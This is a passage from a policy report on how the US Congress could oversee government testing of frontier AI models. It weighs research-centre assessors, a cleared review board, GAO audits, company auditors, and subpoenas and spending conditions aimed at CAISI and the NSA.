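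| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and private verifiers | No section on test results | No section | No section | GAO, but on the government's use of AI | No section on transcripts |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Congress gets a yearly recommendation on federal oversight | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | No new tester | The Pentagon gets companies' reports within 72 hours or seven days | None known | None known | None known | None known |
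| Fiscal 2027 defence and intelligence bills | No new tester known | None known for model tests | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The last two columns cover only what each bill would add to existing law.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards that the NSA uses for AI models. These centres are research organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal would not necessarily need a new law, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

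The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. Those buildings and existing clearances would also limit the risk of leaks, although every extra reader adds to it.

Delay is a bigger problem if the centre has to check each model. If the NSA spends 20 of its 30 days testing Heron and the centre needs another 10 to review the work, the warning would arrive on the last day, with no time for a second test. The centre could save most of that time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and then reviewing only the results close to the threshold.

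The centres have less reason than most AI experts to please developers, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on the developers for money. The federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the government's process for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and an agency decides whether to approve it. The cloud company ordinarily pays its FedRAMP assessor, so the federation's plan has an advantage in independence.

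But the centres would depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office in 2025, his order also stopped work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs another of the federation's candidates. An assessor may be reluctant to criticise a department that can stop its work. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the assessor's funding and requiring it to send its report to the intelligence and armed services committees as well as to the NSA.

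The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. They would take little work to write and would not reveal the benchmark or any test results. A hospital could use them to see whether it qualified for early access to Heron, but not whether officials had favoured a less suitable rival. An independent reviewer would have to compare the applications to determine that.

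### A board of cleared outside experts

A review board with its own staff would be more independent of the Pentagon. It could read results from both CAISI and the NSA, ask about any differences and report to Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did similar work on surveillance until President Trump removed most of its members.

A small board with ten staff, at $250,000 each, would cost $2.5 million a year. That is inexpensive by federal standards but still a quarter of CAISI's regular budget, so Congress should fund the board separately.

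Requiring testers to wait for a board's approval would slow down urgent warnings. The board could instead review tests afterwards and have, say, 30 days to comment on a serious finding. Such a review would come too late to change some decisions about Heron, but it could prevent the same mistake with the next model.

Finding suitable members would be harder. Many leading AI experts work for developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them. The FRONTIER Act forbids a company and the outside firm that audits its compliance from having a financial interest in each other, and Congress could apply the same rule to board members. That rule would shrink the pool of candidates, but according to Mondaq, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 creates a reserve of top non-governmental AI specialists to help the security agencies. Some of them could serve on the board, provided they did not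 review tests they had helped to run.

Board members would need clearances and secure rooms, and more people would be able to leak a dangerous result. But the government already shares assessments with some developers, and a few cleared reviewers would add little to that risk. They could read transcripts where the agencies keep them, so a second archive would be unnecessary.

The president could also dismiss the members, as he did with the privacy board. Congress could let its own leaders appoint them, as it does for the commission that studies economic and security relations with China. Such a board could advise Congress but not give orders to agencies, and the statute would need to give it a right to classified records.

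### Regular GAO audits

Congress could also require the GAO to audit AI testing every year or two. The GAO already has cleared auditors and a science and technology team, so this would probably cost less than a new board. CAISI would still have to answer the auditors' questions, which would be a burden for such a small centre.

GAO reviews often take about a year. Like joint reports by inspectors general, they would therefore suit recurring problems better than decisions about a single model. Much of the work would be ordinary auditing, such as counting test runs, comparing drafts with final reports and checking whether warnings reached the people who needed them. The GAO could hire specialists for the rest, such as judging the hacking tests themselves.

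The GAO has no stake in whether a model passes, because it neither builds nor approves AI. Its independence will depend partly on who fills its vacant top post. It routinely handles secrets, often by sending Congress a classified report and publishing a shorter version. The larger obstacle is that it cannot sue to obtain some intelligence records. A statute on AI tests could remove that limit or give the NSA's part of the audit to the NSA's inspector general.

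### Company auditors and embedded evaluators

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. The companies promised outside auditors, internal controls to monitor what their models can do, and teams to run those controls. An independent committee would oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site.

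The December meeting set a year-end deadline for hiring the auditors, and the companies agreed to set up the teams by the same deadline. iDNES.cz reports that the committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a separate pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a model during training, long before government testers received it.

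All these reviewers would examine companies, which can open their own records but cannot provide the NSA's transcripts or CAISI's emails with the White House. An auditor might find that Heron broke into a network in four of the company's 20 attempts, while the government reported no danger. The auditor could tell the company or the committee that the results disagreed, but could not make the government explain why.

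The auditors may also not be fully independent, because the companies choose them. The FRONTIER Act would bar companies from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but the accord has no publicly known equivalent. Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing the first state law to require annual outside audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. But a state cannot audit a federal agency, so that law does not cover government tests either.

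### What the new Congress could do without a new law

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a reporting bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need some Republican support there. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Without that many votes, Democrats would need a bill that the president could not easily reject.

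Democrats have promised many investigations, including into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, chip exports, and ties between the White House and the AI industry. None of these is specifically about how the government tests models, although an inquiry into the White House's ties could easily extend to the June restrictions and the secret testing framework.

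Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues also report that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A select committee could help oversee AI testing because, if the House gave it the authority, it could request CAISI's and the NSA's results together.

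Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so agencies could ignore its questions.

A committee can start with a hearing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified about CAISI's budget in July, and a new chairman could ask him who told the centre to stop publishing. The intelligence committees could ask the NSA's director in closed session how many attempts were behind each result. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers need not testify, so Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would probably refuse to appear.

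If officials will not answer, a committee can subpoena them or their documents. A well-written subpoena to the Commerce Department would cover any instruction to stop publishing, a list of every evaluation, and all draft and final reports. A chairman's request under the export-control law should be enough to obtain what Anthropic told the department during the June dispute.

Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is slow. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress, and it has generally declined when the president had ordered the official to withhold the material. The House can sue, but a lawsuit may outlast the Congress that began it. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021.

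A committee may find it easier to get information from developers. It could subpoena OpenAI for its testing agreement with CAISI and any findings the company received, and a private promise of confidentiality would not normally excuse OpenAI from complying. But the committee would get only what the government had shared with the company, and classified results would need special handling.

Congress can also put conditions on money. The conditions have to be in a spending law, but Congress passes spending laws every year, and the president cannot reject one without risking a shutdown of the agencies it funds. The Senate's defence bill, which Field describes, would limit some officials' travel until the Pentagon delivers certain reports. A similar condition could withhold travel money from the Office of the National Cyber Director until it sends Congress a list of AI tests. Withholding CAISI's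 own small budget would be a mistake, because it would reduce the testing Congress wants to examine.

A new chairman of the House science committee could start a GAO review by letter, because federal law requires GAO to evaluate a government programme when a committee with jurisdiction asks. The committee could ask in January for an audit of CAISI's transcripts, publication decisions and treatment of drafts, before any vote on H.R. 9363 or its successor.
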